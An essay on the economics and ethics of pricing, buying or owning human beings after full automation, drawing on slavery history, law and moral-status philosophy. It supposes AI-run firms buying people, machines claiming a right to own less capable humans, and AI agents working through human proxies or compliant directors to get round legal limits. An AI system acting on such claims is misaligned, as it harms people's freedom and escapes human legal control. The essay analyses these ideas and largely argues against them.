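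The price of an enslaved person could differ from the value of a free worker's wages for the same job. Williamson and Cain report considerable evidence that owners forced people to work harder than they would have chosen to if free, which raised y. But owners also had to pay for managing enslaved workers, as well as for their food and shelter, according to Econlib. The price also depended on buyers expecting the law to keep enforcing their ownership. One series for New Orleans field hands fell from $1,451 in 1860 to $1,116 in 1862, after the Civil War had put the future of slavery in doubt.

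### What automation would do to the price

New machines have raised the price of people before. The cotton gin, invented in the 1790s, separated cotton fibre from seed, and English spinning and weaving machines created a huge demand for the fibre. Williamson and Cain think the popular story about the gin is only partly true and that the English machines mattered too. People still had to pick the cotton, so these inventions made pickers more valuable, and the price of a prime field hand in New Orleans rose from $520 in 1800 to $1,800 in 1860. Repair workers gained in the same way in the previous section's hypothetical economy, when machines could do desk work but not repairs. A free worker would receive the gain as a higher wage, but an enslaved worker's owner would keep it.

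Full automation would instead lower the price. Once machines can do every job, no one will pay more for a person's work than the compute to replace it would cost, whether the person is hired or owned. In the table, a 60% fall in yearly product, from $40,000 to $16,000, cuts the price by 96%. The price falls by a larger percentage because the person's keep costs as much as before.

The buyer's wealth isn't part of the formula. A trillionaire who can get the same work from a machine for $16,000 a year has no reason to value the person's work at more than that. If machines made the world much richer, the interest rate might change, but this could easily lower the price further. Suppose that rapid growth allowed investors to earn 20% a year elsewhere. The person who produces $40,000 would then be worth about $124,000 instead of $384,000, even though they produced just as much.

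A buyer who expected automation would offer less. Suppose the person will produce $40,000 a year for five years and nothing for the next 25. If the owner can abandon the person after five years, the price is about $108,000. If he must keep providing food and shelter until year 30, it is about −$57,000, so he would want to be paid to take the person on. American law forbade owners to abandon their slaves, according to Williamson and Cain. Without such a law, the price could not fall below zero, because the owner could abandon the person, who would then bear the cost of food and shelter.

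People could still fetch a positive price. In Restrepo's model, average wages after AGI are at least as high as before, so most people would still produce more than their keep and an owner could profit from them. In the scenario Barnett fears, wages fall below subsistence and people would produce less than their keep, unless an owner could force more work out of them than they would do freely or keep them for less. Some people hope that a machine owner would look after its slaves because they were valuable property, which depends on the slaves producing comfortably more than their keep.

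A fall in the value of what slaves produce wouldn't necessarily end slavery either. Sutch explains that if growing cotton had become unprofitable, the price of slaves or land would have fallen until owning slaves was profitable again. Slavery can survive in this way as long as slave labor produces any surplus.

### Would anyone enslave workers who were already cheap?

The price formula assumes that somebody is able and willing to hold people by force. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Evsey Domar, 1970) proposes an explanation of when this happens. Where land is free for the taking, a labourer can farm his own plot and won't work for a landowner for less than he would make there, so the landowner can't profit from hiring him. If the law binds the labourer to the landowner, however, the landowner can give him only enough to live on and keep the rest of what he produces. Domar's main example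 was Russia, where the state bound peasants to the land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as the country expanded and labour became scarce.

On this account, slavery is pointless when labour is abundant. Competition for jobs pushes the free wage down towards subsistence, so a free worker costs no more than a slave and needs no guards. Domar's reasoning implies that few people would be held in bondage for their work if machines provided abundant labour of every kind. During partial automation, however, human labour in the remaining jobs might be scarce and valuable enough to make bondage profitable.

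Domar knew that scarce labour didn't always lead to serfdom, since the Black Death made labour scarce in western Europe and serfdom declined there. He concluded that the outcome also depended on politics, in particular on whether the government would help landowners hold their workers.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, presents a model that accommodates both histories. An employer offers a worker a reward for good results but can also spend money on coercion ("guns"). Coercion makes it worse for the worker to refuse the job, so the employer can offer a smaller reward. This saves the most when the employer wants a lot of effort, because hard work succeeds more often and the reward must be paid more often. Coercion therefore increases when the worker's output is worth more, and decreases when the worker has a better outside option.

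Scarce labour raises the value of what each worker produces, which encourages coercion, as Domar expected. It also gives workers better alternatives, which discourages coercion. In the model, a shortage of workers increases coercion only if the first effect is larger.

Abundant labour reverses both effects. If machines did much of the work, employers would gain less from forcing anyone to work, but people with no other way to live would be easier to force. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger while human work still produces a surplus. Once workers produce less than their keep, coercing them for their output makes no sense, because the employer would be paying to force people to do work that a machine does more cheaply. Before that point, a dividend or government payment that someone could live on could matter a great deal, because it would improve their outside option without making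 their work more valuable. In the model, low-value work and a good outside option both protect workers from coercion, and these workers would have both.

Slavery today is a reason not to rely too heavily on Domar. Williamson and Cain write that several million people are still enslaved and, citing campaign groups such as Anti-Slavery International, that a person sells for $100 or less in many places. Many of these places also have plenty of free workers who can be hired cheaply, yet slavery persists. One possible reason, from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, is that it takes little to coerce the very poor. We would also expect a low price if the surplus is small and the buyer may lose the person at any time because ownership is illegal.

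### Buyers who don't need the work

A buyer might want a person for something other than what the person produces. This adds a yearly benefit b to the formula, so the surplus becomes y + b − k. Suppose a person produces nothing and costs $15,000 a year to keep, but a very rich buyer would give $100,000 a year for their presence. At a 5% discount rate over 30 years, the buyer would pay up to about $1.3 million. The buyer's wealth matters because richer people can spend more on what they like.

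A buyer might not have to pay as much as they would be willing to. If only a million buyers had the wish and eight billion people could satisfy it equally well, the buyers could choose those who would accept the least. A high price requires either a great many buyers or a wish that only a few people can satisfy. Buyers would also need some reason to prefer owning a person to hiring one.

Display is the oldest of these motives. Williamson and Cain note that buying even one slave gave an owner some status in a society where a slave cost as much as a house. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that rich households kept servants visibly idle to show that they could afford to. On this view, a person with no productive value could be worth owning because their upkeep was a waste of money. But owning a human would impress nobody if humans were cheap,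 and collectors would presumably want rare ones, such as champions or the descendants of famous people.

People already rent out their bodies for display. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that when RentAHuman opened, one offer was $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. *The website where crypto promoters pay people to tattoo ads on themselves* (Brown, June 2026) described a 21-year-old in Florida who offered about $3,000 in cryptocurrency for a forehead tattoo. A man in Chennai apparently had it done, in a region where many labourers earn less than $10 a day. This falls between hire and sale, because the job took an afternoon but the mark is permanent. The buyers were human, but the case shows how far a seller's poverty can lower the price of something most people wouldn't sell at all.

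The market for people as research subjects is much larger. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that the recruitment platform Prolific supplied more than 8 million hours of human input to academic studies and AI developers in 2025. Some of this demand is likely to end once it is met. RentAHuman's founders say its jobs include recording household chores to train robots, and a robot that has learned the chores no longer needs the recordings. Machines' demand for studies of human bodies and minds might last longer, especially if they were designing medicines for people. Even then, researchers can copy data at no cost and rarely need to study everybody.

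Buyers who wanted company might find that ownership spoiled it. The patients and art buyers in the previous section seemed to want a connection with another person. A companion who isn't allowed to leave can provide attention, but the owner can't tell whether it is friendship. That wouldn't matter to a buyer who only wanted someone in the room or a human voice at dinner, but machines might satisfy that wish too.

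Finally, the law reserves some powers for human beings, such as voting and holding public office. An AI system that couldn't legally own property might need a person to own it on the system's behalf. A signature that released a billion dollars would be worth a great deal to the system, but almost any adult could provide one, so competition would keep the fee low unless the law already required a particular person's signature. Enslaved Americans couldn't vote, and the law generally didn't recognise their contracts, so a legal slave would have been useless as a signatory. The buyer would therefore need someone who was legally free but obedient in practice. That person would lose all value to the buyer if the law gave machines the same powers.

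### Why the value of a statistical life is not a price

Governments already publish a dollar figure that sounds like the price of a person, called the *value of a statistical life*. Officials use it to decide whether a safety measure, such as a crash barrier, is worth its cost. Each American agency sets its own figure, and the Department of Transportation's is $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars.

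The figure comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. The life saved is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it would be. Much of the evidence comes from economists' estimates of how much extra pay people get for more dangerous jobs.

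The $13.7 million figure reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, not what a buyer would pay to own them. They value their lives for their own reasons, including some that would never interest a buyer. The amount they pay to avoid a small risk also can't be scaled up to certain death. Someone who pays $137 to avoid a tiny risk probably doesn't have $13.7 million to escape certain death, and might refuse to accept it for any amount of money. In analysing a crash barrier, the Department would use the same $13.7 million for the worker in the earlier example, whose labour would fetch $384,000, and for a retired person whose labour would fetch less than nothing.

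Automation could therefore push the two figures in opposite directions. If people stopped working but lived well on dividends from machines, their productive price would collapse while they spent more than ever on safety. If they lost their wages and received nothing in return, they would have little to spend on safety. Economists who measured their willingness to pay would find a low value of a statistical life, although each person would lose as much as before by dying.

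## Could it ever be right to sell a person, or oneself, to a very rich buyer?

A person could fetch a high price without anyone having the right to sell them. Whether anyone could have that right depends on who is selling what. A slaveholder or a parent might sell someone else. An adult might sell herself permanently, letting the buyer command her, resell her and bring her back by force if she left. Or she might hire out her work and keep the right to quit. Hardly anyone now defends selling another person against their will, and most people accept hiring, so philosophers mainly argue about whether people may sell themselves.

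Suppose a firm run by a machine offers Clara, an adult of sound mind, a billion dollars for lifelong ownership of her. She understands the terms and nobody has threatened her. The offer is about 2,600 times what the labour of the $40,000-a-year worker in the previous section would fetch, so the firm presumably wants her for something other than her work. The money would go to her family, which avoids the English jurist William Blackstone's objection, made in the 1760s, that someone who sells himself gets nothing for the sale because a slave's property belongs to the master.

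### What the law allows

No court would hold Clara to this bargain. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person subject to "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The definition makes no exception for people who agreed to be enslaved. It also doesn't require legal title, as the law professor Jean Allain explains in *Slavery Convention*, a note for the United Nations. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the powers of ownership to mean control that significantly deprives a person of liberty, with intent to exploit them. If the firm called its contract a "lifetime service agreement" and then stopped Clara from leaving, it could still be holding her as a slave.

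Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) prohibits slavery, servitude and the slave trade in all its forms. Even if a very rich buyer paid a poor country to legalise the sale, that country would still owe all other states a duty to protect people from slavery, which the International Court of Justice recognised in 1970. Allain writes that by then there was growing agreement that no treaty could set the ban aside.

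In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude. It binds private individuals as well as governments, according to the Constitution Annotated's *Thirteenth Amendment* (2022), the official commentary. The amendment exempts punishment for crime, and the Supreme Court has also allowed conscription, compulsory road work and laws that made sailors serve out their contracts. Otherwise, an employer can't use force or the threat of prison to make someone carry out a promise to work.

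The leading case, *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), began with a farm worker who took a $15 advance and left before the year was up. Alabama law presumed that a worker who did this and didn't repay the money had intended fraud, which was punishable by a fine or hard labour. The Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that a worker's agreement to do a job did not make it lawful to force him to do it. Ninety years earlier, Indiana's highest court had freed Mary Clark, a Black woman bound by a twenty-year indenture, ruling that enforcing it against her will would be involuntary servitude. *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor* (Pope 2010) calls this protection an *inalienable right* to quit work, meaning a right that its holder cannot give up or sell, even by free consent.

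The firm might try to get the same result through debt. It could pay the billion in advance as salary and demand it back if Clara resigned. Courts do order people to repay money, and the Supreme Court has accepted that someone may voluntarily work off a debt. But few families could return a billion dollars after spending some of it, so the debt might keep Clara from leaving almost as effectively as locking her in. A 1956 treaty addresses arrangements of this sort by requiring states to abolish *debt bondage*, in which a debtor pledges personal services and the work either isn't credited against the debt or has no fixed length.

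### Could the buyer be a machine?

A machine could not buy Clara, or anything else, in its own name today. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, describes AI systems as "tools and property". States could make them legal persons that can own things and sue, as they have already done with companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman argues that no state has to do so and that for now none should. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car instead, even though the car would own nothing.

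Under the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws, software can make a binding contract for the person or company that uses it. If the software makes a mistake, the law holds its user responsible. Some lawyers have compared this with ancient Rome, where a slave was not a legal person but could run a business with assets his master had set aside (the *peculium*). Chesterman finds the comparison interesting but doubts that the law of slavery is the best model.

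The firm would therefore be Clara's legal buyer. If the firm also owns the machine that runs it, Clara would have the same owner as the machine that chose her.

This legal incapacity might not constrain a capable machine very much. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to make growing use of contracts and courts, for example to license a patent or to sue a supplier who fails to deliver. AI agents have no standing to sue, but Kolt points out that they could ask people to act for them through websites such as RentAHuman. A machine could also get most of the benefits of ownership through a firm whose human directors approved whatever it proposed. Clara is protected instead by the bans on slavery, which apply to any kind of owner. The Thirteenth Amendment declares that slavery shall not exist, so it forbids ownership by a machine as well as by a person.

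### Mill: freedom to give up freedom

The law could change, so it matters whether the ban is right. The philosopher John Stuart Mill defended it in *Applications*, the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill generally opposed interfering with choices that affect only the chooser. He thought that a voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is good for the chooser, or at least endurable, and that people usually do best when left to pursue their own good in their own way. But someone who sells herself gives up all later use of her freedom. Her staying is no longer evidence that she finds her life endurable, because she can't leave.

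Suppose the firm offered Clara an ordinary job instead, at $33 million a year for 30 years. Each year she stayed would be new evidence that the job suited her, whereas if she sold herself, she would give such evidence only on the day she signed. A higher price makes it more credible that she wanted the deal that day, but it isn't evidence of how she will feel in the tenth year. So the buyer's wealth doesn't change Mill's verdict. His argument also doesn't assume that the offer is coercive or unfair, so it applies even to a generous one.

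Lincoln made a related point in *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, where he mocked a minister who thought slavery was good for some people. Lincoln found it odd that slavery was the only good thing nobody ever sought for himself. Clara is hardly a counterexample, because she wants the money for her family and would surely take it without becoming a slave if she could.

Mill also claimed that it is not freedom to be allowed to give up one's freedom, but this is less convincing. A volunteer for a fatal mission gives up all future freedom too, and few people think the law should stop him. Clara's billion might give her children more choices than she would lose. The argument about evidence is better because it explains why a contract she can leave is preferable to one that imposes the same duties but doesn't let her leave.

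Mill saw that this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and suggested that perhaps only contracts about money should allow no way out. He also thought that people who encourage others to rely on them take on moral obligations, which remain even if the law lets them withdraw. On this view, if Clara left after a year, she might well owe the firm some of its money back, but the firm would have no right to keep her.

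### Nozick: the right to sell what is yours

The American libertarian Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote briefly that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. On the usual reading, he thought that people own themselves, and that an owner who can't sell something doesn't fully own it. If Clara may sell her house, it would be strange if she had less authority over her own body.

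Nozick also gave an influential account of coercion. Roughly, a threat makes someone worse off than they would otherwise be, or than they are entitled to be, whereas an offer gives them an extra option. If Clara refuses the billion, she keeps everything she had, so the firm has not coerced her, and it would not be coercing her if it offered a trillion.

Nozick would say much the same if machines had taken all the jobs and Clara was starving. In his view, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. But he also held that nobody may take unowned resources in a way that leaves others worse off than if the resources had stayed open to all. If the firm and others like it had taken so much land and energy that people could no longer feed themselves, the firms would not be entitled to all of it. So Nozick's verdict can depend on how the buyer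 became rich, though not on the size of its fortune.

Clara can already spend her life obeying the firm by choosing to obey it every morning. The slave contract that a defender of Nozick wants the law to permit would add only the firm's power to force her once she has changed her mind. The state would have to supply that force or let the firm use its own.

Nozick's defender can reply that contracts often bind people who have changed their minds. Lenders grant mortgages because courts will enforce them, and the firm would pay a billion dollars only if it expected to keep Clara. The ban does have the drawback of preventing her from giving her family a fortune. But a court enforces a mortgage by taking the house, and the borrower is free to walk away, whereas enforcing Clara's contract could mean decades of violence against her because of one signature. Someone can believe that people own themselves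 and still think that no promise entitles another person to inflict that violence.

### Ellerman: can anyone hand over their own agency?

The economist and philosopher David Ellerman argues in *Property and Contract in Economics* (1992) that Clara cannot do what the contract requires. If she rents the firm her van, the firm decides how to use it and is responsible for the results, but she can't hand over her own agency in this way. If she robbed a bank on the firm's orders, she would still have decided to do it, and a court would convict her along with whoever gave the order. Slave states faced the same difficulty, because they treated slaves as property when they were sold but held them responsible as persons for their crimes.

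Ellerman therefore regards a contract to become a thing as a fraud that the law should not recognise. The buyer's wealth makes no difference, since nobody can acquire another person's agency at any price. The contract would be void even if the terms were generous and the buyer had not coerced or exploited the seller.

The firm could reply that it needs only the legal power to command, confine and resell Clara, not her agency. A legal system can create that power, as the American one once did. Ellerman is right that such a system rests on a fiction. Yet the law uses other fictions, such as the personhood of companies, without obvious injustice, so we still need to know why this one is wrong. We probably can't explain that without mentioning what the owner may do to the slave, which brings us back towards Mill's view.

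Ellerman's argument applies to ordinary employment as well as slavery, because an employee can't transfer her agency for eight hours any more than for a lifetime. He accepts this and concludes that the people who work in firms should own them instead of hiring themselves out. Anyone who thinks that an ordinary job is acceptable and a lifelong sale is not needs a different reason for the distinction, and the obvious one is that an employee has the right to quit.

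### Is the price itself a problem?

Some critics of markets object to putting a price on certain things. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin discussed things that people may give away but not sell, such as a baby, whom parents can give up for adoption. Radin thought that our bodies, relationships and some other things are so bound up with who we are that treating them as interchangeable with money damages us. Pricing can also affect people who don't sell. If babies had market prices, even parents who would never sell might start to think of their children in terms of price.

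On this view, a very rich buyer makes matters worse. A sale for a billion dollars would be famous, and everyone would learn that people like Clara had a going rate. But Radin also recognised what she called the *double bind*. Poor people may suffer if we let them sell something so personal, but they may also suffer if we stop them, because they stay poor and lose the money they would have made. If Clara were desperate, forbidding the sale would not be enough to help her.

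Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that different things should be valued in different ways, such as by using, respecting or loving them. It is fine to value a toaster only for its use, but a person should be respected. This resembles Kant's distinction between price and dignity. On Anderson's view, paying a billion dollars for a person values them highly but in the wrong way. A collector may pay a fortune for a vase and lock it in a cupboard, but it would be wrong to shut Clara away like that, even in a palace. Even if the firm treated her with perfect courtesy, she would depend on its choosing to continue. The sale would be wrong even without coercion and at a good price, so greater wealth can't make it right.

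Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply to such arguments in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). Their principle is that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They think the meaning of a payment is mostly a matter of convention, and that we should change a convention if it prevents beneficial trades. This is a serious challenge to Radin and Anderson in cases such as kidneys, which people may already donate.

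It helps the firm much less. Brennan and Jaworski agree that some things, including slaves, should not be for sale because nobody should have them in the first place. To apply their principle, we have to ask whether Clara may give herself to the firm for nothing. The billion would not make an acceptable transfer wrong or a wrong one acceptable. Brennan and Jaworski allow that a sale may be wrong because the buyer cheats or coerces the seller, but a large payment alone is neither fraud nor coercion. So Clara's case depends on whether anyone may own her.

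Debra Satz gives the buyer's wealth a larger role. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she asks whether people in a market know too little or are too vulnerable to bargain, and whether the market causes extreme harm to them or to society. Clara may not be poor, but nobody can know what thirty years as a firm's property would be like. If she were poor, the gap between her needs and the firm's resources would count against the sale, because the firm could dictate the terms. Satz also cares whether people can live together as equals. One sale might not affect this much, but a million sales would create a class of people who had to obey the richest machines or their owners. Such a market could also limit the choices of people outside it. If lenders could accept borrowers themselves as security, anyone who refused might find it hard to get a loan.

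### A billion dollars may be too little

An offer so large that almost nobody could turn it down is not necessarily coercive. People also find it hard to turn down a wonderful job, and we don't usually say that the employer forced them to take it. It would be different if the firm had deliberately ruined Clara first, or was withholding money that it owed her. Her family might coerce her even if the firm did not, because her relatives would become billionaires if she signed. Research ethicists also worry about *undue inducement*, in which a large payment leads people to take risks that they would otherwise have weighed properly. This would be a good reason to give Clara a year to think about the offer.

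*Exploitation* usually means taking unfair advantage of someone. Even a buyer who pays a billion dollars could be doing this, if we judge the fairness of a price by what the buyer gains or can afford. If the firm had $100 trillion, a billion would be 0.001% of its wealth, like a dollar to someone who had $100,000. If it valued owning Clara at $50 billion, it would keep $49 billion of the benefit. And if she were starving and had no other offers, it could probably buy her for $10,000.

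So a very rich buyer can exploit people even at prices that would astonish them. The firm could correct this by paying more, but no payment would restore Clara's right to leave. Exploitation is therefore an objection to the terms, but it can't be the whole objection to the sale.

The buyer's wealth is most likely to change the verdict when the money would do enormous good. If $5,000 could save a life, a billion dollars could save 200,000 lives. Saving that many people may outweigh even the strong presumption against sacrificing one. If Clara agreed to the sale for this reason, we would probably admire her, as we admire people who die to save strangers.

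Clara might be right to accept an offer that the firm was wrong to make. The firm could save the same 200,000 people without owning anyone, and it chose to make their rescue conditional on her slavery. It is harder to say whether a court should enforce the contract, because the firm would not pay if it knew the court would refuse. But if courts enforced such contracts, rich buyers would have a reason to hold back their help until somebody sold herself. The same sum might also tempt a town to sell one of its residents without that person's consent.

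### Lincoln: owned by the next abler person

A much abler buyer might claim Clara by right instead of making an offer. In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a fragment that editors tentatively date to 1854, Lincoln examined the reasons a man, A, might give for enslaving another man, B. If A's reason is that he has lighter skin, then by the same rule he must be a slave to the first man he meets whose skin is lighter than his. If his reason is superior intellect, he must be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer than he is. If A says only that enslaving B is in his interest, then B may enslave A whenever B can make it his own interest to do so.

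If people were allowed to own anyone less intelligent than themselves, then in a group of five people who differ in intellect, only the cleverest would be safe from slavery. A machine cleverer than all five would be allowed to own them all. A slaveholder in Lincoln's day could hope never to meet his intellectual superior, or could deny that he had met one, but it would be difficult to deny the superiority of a machine that was better at everything. A rule based on wealth would work the same way, and would let the first machine richer than today's billionaires own them.

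Lincoln's argument works very well against people who want to own others and not be owned themselves. It is weaker against the machine, which could accept the rule because it had no superior, though it might hesitate if it expected someone to build an abler machine soon. The argument also fails against a rule that lets a being own anything below a certain level of ability, however able its own superiors are. People often defend owning cattle this way, by saying that cattle lack reason altogether and not just that they have less of it than we do. A machine could set the level above human beings. Lincoln's argument doesn't show that this would be a mistake. Whether it would be depends on whether abler beings have a higher moral status.

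In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, a letter of 1809, Jefferson denied that ability confers any right of ownership. He wrote that Isaac Newton understood more than other people but was not therefore lord of their persons or property. Jefferson was still unsure whether Black people were equal to white people in talent, but thought their rights did not depend on it. He also owned hundreds of people, which shows that someone can hold this principle without acting on it. Unlike Lincoln's argument, the principle would apply even to the most capable machine. But Jefferson gives no reason for it, so the letter offers no argument that could persuade a machine that disagreed.

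Neither argument applies to an offer like the one to Clara, where the firm bases its claim to own her on her agreement, not on being cleverer. If that claim fails, it will be for reasons like Mill's.

### What if the machines were persons?

Chesterman argues that no AI system yet shows evidence of consciousness, and he warns that comparing AI with enslaved people risks trivialising what those people achieved in winning their rights. If he is right, owning an AI system sets no more of a precedent for owning people than owning a loom does. He accepts that this could change if a machine showed consciousness, empathy and accountability.

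If it did change, people who went on owning such machines would need a reason, and we could test it as Lincoln tested A's. If the reason is that we made them, parents could own their children. If it is that they are made of silicon, a machine could claim the right to own us because we are made of flesh. If it is that they are useful to us, we might be useful to them. If it is that they don't mind, because we designed them to enjoy serving, a firm could breed human beings to enjoy it too. Those people's contentment would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good for them, since the firm would have produced it for its own benefit.

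Owning machines that were persons would not cancel the human claim to freedom. People don't lose their rights by violating someone else's; it is still wrong to rob a thief. Many humans, including children, would also have had no part in it. But our claim would be less persuasive, because a machine that wanted to own people could point out that we had accepted its principle while we were the owners. It would also be dangerous, because the contracts, registries and police needed to keep persons as property would already exist, and a change in the law would be enough to apply them to us.

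Treating machines as persons too early also has drawbacks. Makers could avoid responsibility for harm their machines did, as in the case of the self-driving car, and the machines could hold wealth in their own names. We could still restrain a machine without owning it, as the law already restrains dangerous people without making them anyone's property. Human beings are probably safest under the principle that no person may own another, whatever either is made of, and we could not consistently rely on that principle while owning machines we knew to be persons.

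## Would more capable beings matter more than humans?

Most people think it is worse to kill a person than to kill a mouse. They usually explain this by pointing to things that people can do and mice can't, such as reasoning, planning and taking responsibility for their actions. But if those abilities put people above mice, a being with much greater abilities might belong just as far above people. A machine could then accept Lincoln's argument about slaveholders and still claim a right to own us, on the grounds that we fall below the level that matters.

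Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show either that extra ability stops adding to a being's worth at some point or that human worth never depended on ability.

### Higher status and larger interests

Suppose a human and a conscious machine both have a headache, and there is only enough relief for one. If the machine had higher moral status, its pain would count for more than an equally bad human pain. But the machine might deserve the relief even if its status were the same as the human's. If it thought a thousand times faster than the human, an hour's headache could feel like six weeks to it, so relief would spare it much more suffering.

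Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*, and a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a *super-beneficiary*. This distinction may not matter much when we are deciding whom to help. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks we should weight the strength of an interest by the status of whoever has it. If we multiply the two, a machine with twice our status has the same claim to relief as a machine with our status but twice the pain.

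The difference between having larger interests and having higher status matters more for rights. A hospital may give a scarce heart to a patient of 20 ahead of a patient of 90, because the younger patient has more to gain, but it may not kill the 90-year-old for her heart. Machines with larger interests than ours might get help before us. If they had higher status, it might also be permissible to sacrifice us for them.

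### Is there any status above personhood?

In 2009 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that there is probably no moral status higher than that of persons. He took a person to be a being that can act on reasons and join in holding others to account. He defended the *threshold view*, on which everyone with these capacities has the same status, however well or badly they use them. This explains why a wise judge and a gullible gambler have an equal right to life. Buchanan thought that improving someone's reasoning far beyond the human range would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

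Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that a higher status is possible and likely. He calls beings that have it *post-persons*. He compares personhood to the intermediate class at a Spanish language school. Students with quite different levels of Spanish share the class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Agar calls this a *weak threshold*, because moderate differences above it don't matter but very large ones might. Buchanan needs a *strong threshold*, above which no improvement could ever matter. We would expect humans to be equal in either case, since everyone we have met would be in the intermediate class, so human equality is no reason to prefer Buchanan's view to Agar's.

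Buchanan also held that persons are inviolable, which seems to leave no room for anyone to have greater protection. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone thinks persons are strictly inviolable. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent a very large number of murders. McMahan concludes that animals and people are all violable, but to very different degrees.

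McMahan imagines *supra-persons*, whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. Suppose we may kill an innocent person only to save about 1,000 others. McMahan finds it plausible that we could kill an ordinary person to save 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

McMahan's example shows that degrees of inviolability make sense, but it doesn't show that intelligence would raise anyone's degree. He also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for wellbeing. If their lives contained 10% more good than ours, saving 909 of them would do as much good as saving 1,000 of us, and we would have to save 1,100 of us to justify killing one of them. Larger interests could therefore produce his lower figures without any difference in status. But we don't let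 the size of a human being's future decide whether we may kill them, so we would need a reason to let it decide for supra-persons.

Buchanan's best argument is that nobody can say what would give a being a higher status. Someone who could do enormous sums in her head would just seem like a very clever person. Agar replies that we should expect this difficulty, because understanding a proof properly means being able to work through its steps, even if slowly and with mistakes. If we properly understood the kind of reasoning that made someone a post-person, we could do some of it ourselves, so we would be post-persons too.

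This explains how a higher status could exist without our being able to describe it, but it isn't evidence that one does. Agar argues for that by induction. We already know of three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Knowledge of English has a limit, because the language contains only what its speakers have put into it, but there seems to be no limit to how well a being could reason about what to do. Agar thinks this apparently endless range probably contains a further level of status. He compares his argument to the reasoning behind the search for intelligent life on other planets, and considers his stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

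Rocks, animals and persons are only three cases, and rocks hardly count because they have no moral status. Animals differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from most animals because they can be held responsible for what they do. Each difference is a new kind of capacity. If this pattern holds, we should expect a level above persons to require another new kind of capacity, not just better reasoning.

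But history also gives us a reason to be suspicious of ranking more capable beings above humans, because earlier rankings of reasoning beings turned out to be wrong. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021) points out that slave-owning societies generally assumed that enslaved people had a lower moral status. Aristotle thought that some people lacked the capacity for serious deliberation and were natural slaves.

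Agar thinks we should accept the judgment of beings who reason better than we do, provided they are sincere. He finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. David Wasserman, one of his critics, considers it extreme to expect expert reasoning to settle moral questions as it does mathematical ones. Mathematicians also gain nothing when we believe them, whereas post-persons who concluded that they outranked us would gain a right to use us. Requiring sincerity isn't much of a safeguard, because many slaveholders sincerely believed that they outranked the people they enslaved.

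The philosopher David DeGrazia tries to describe the beings that Buchanan finds hard to imagine. In his example, set in 2145, genetically enhanced people speak a dozen languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it, and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They see unenhanced people as haphazard moral agents. DeGrazia argues that they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable for its behaviour, but we don't think this makes it our equal. Enhanced people might likewise be unimpressed by our limited accountability.

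A defender of the threshold can reply that even an unreliable person may act on a reason we give her, whereas we can only train a dog. Because persons respond to reasons, we have a duty to persuade them instead of manipulating them. It isn't clear what further duty we would have towards someone just because she responded to reasons more reliably. We might admire her more, as we already admire unusually good people without thinking they have a stronger right to life.

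DeGrazia is inclined to reject ranks of moral status. On his preferred view, all sentient beings have the same status, and we may treat them differently only because their interests differ. Post-persons would then not outrank us, but we would not outrank mice either. Post-persons could still deserve more than us if their interests were larger.

Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, suggests that we might fail to meet the standards for personhood once better reasoners existed. Our standard for a good enough reason depends on how we live and what people like us can manage. Beings that lived for 100,000 years might think of us as gadflies that couldn't hold a thought long enough to reason. Sparrow compares this to how we deny children personhood although they can reason to some extent. But most people think children have full moral status and lack only some of an adult's authority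 and responsibility. If post-persons treated us like children, we might lose our say in how they ran the world, but they would have no right to experiment on us.

### Would it be wrong to create post-persons?

Agar thinks we shouldn't create post-persons, even though he assumes they would treat us exactly as we deserved. He worries that once they existed, we would deserve less.

At present, it might be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town, but it isn't permissible to kill people in medical experiments, even if the results would be very useful. Persons may have this protection because they can reason. If so, we would keep it whatever else came into existence. But persons may instead have it because nobody involved has a higher status, and then we would lose it when post-persons, who would have a higher status, arrived.

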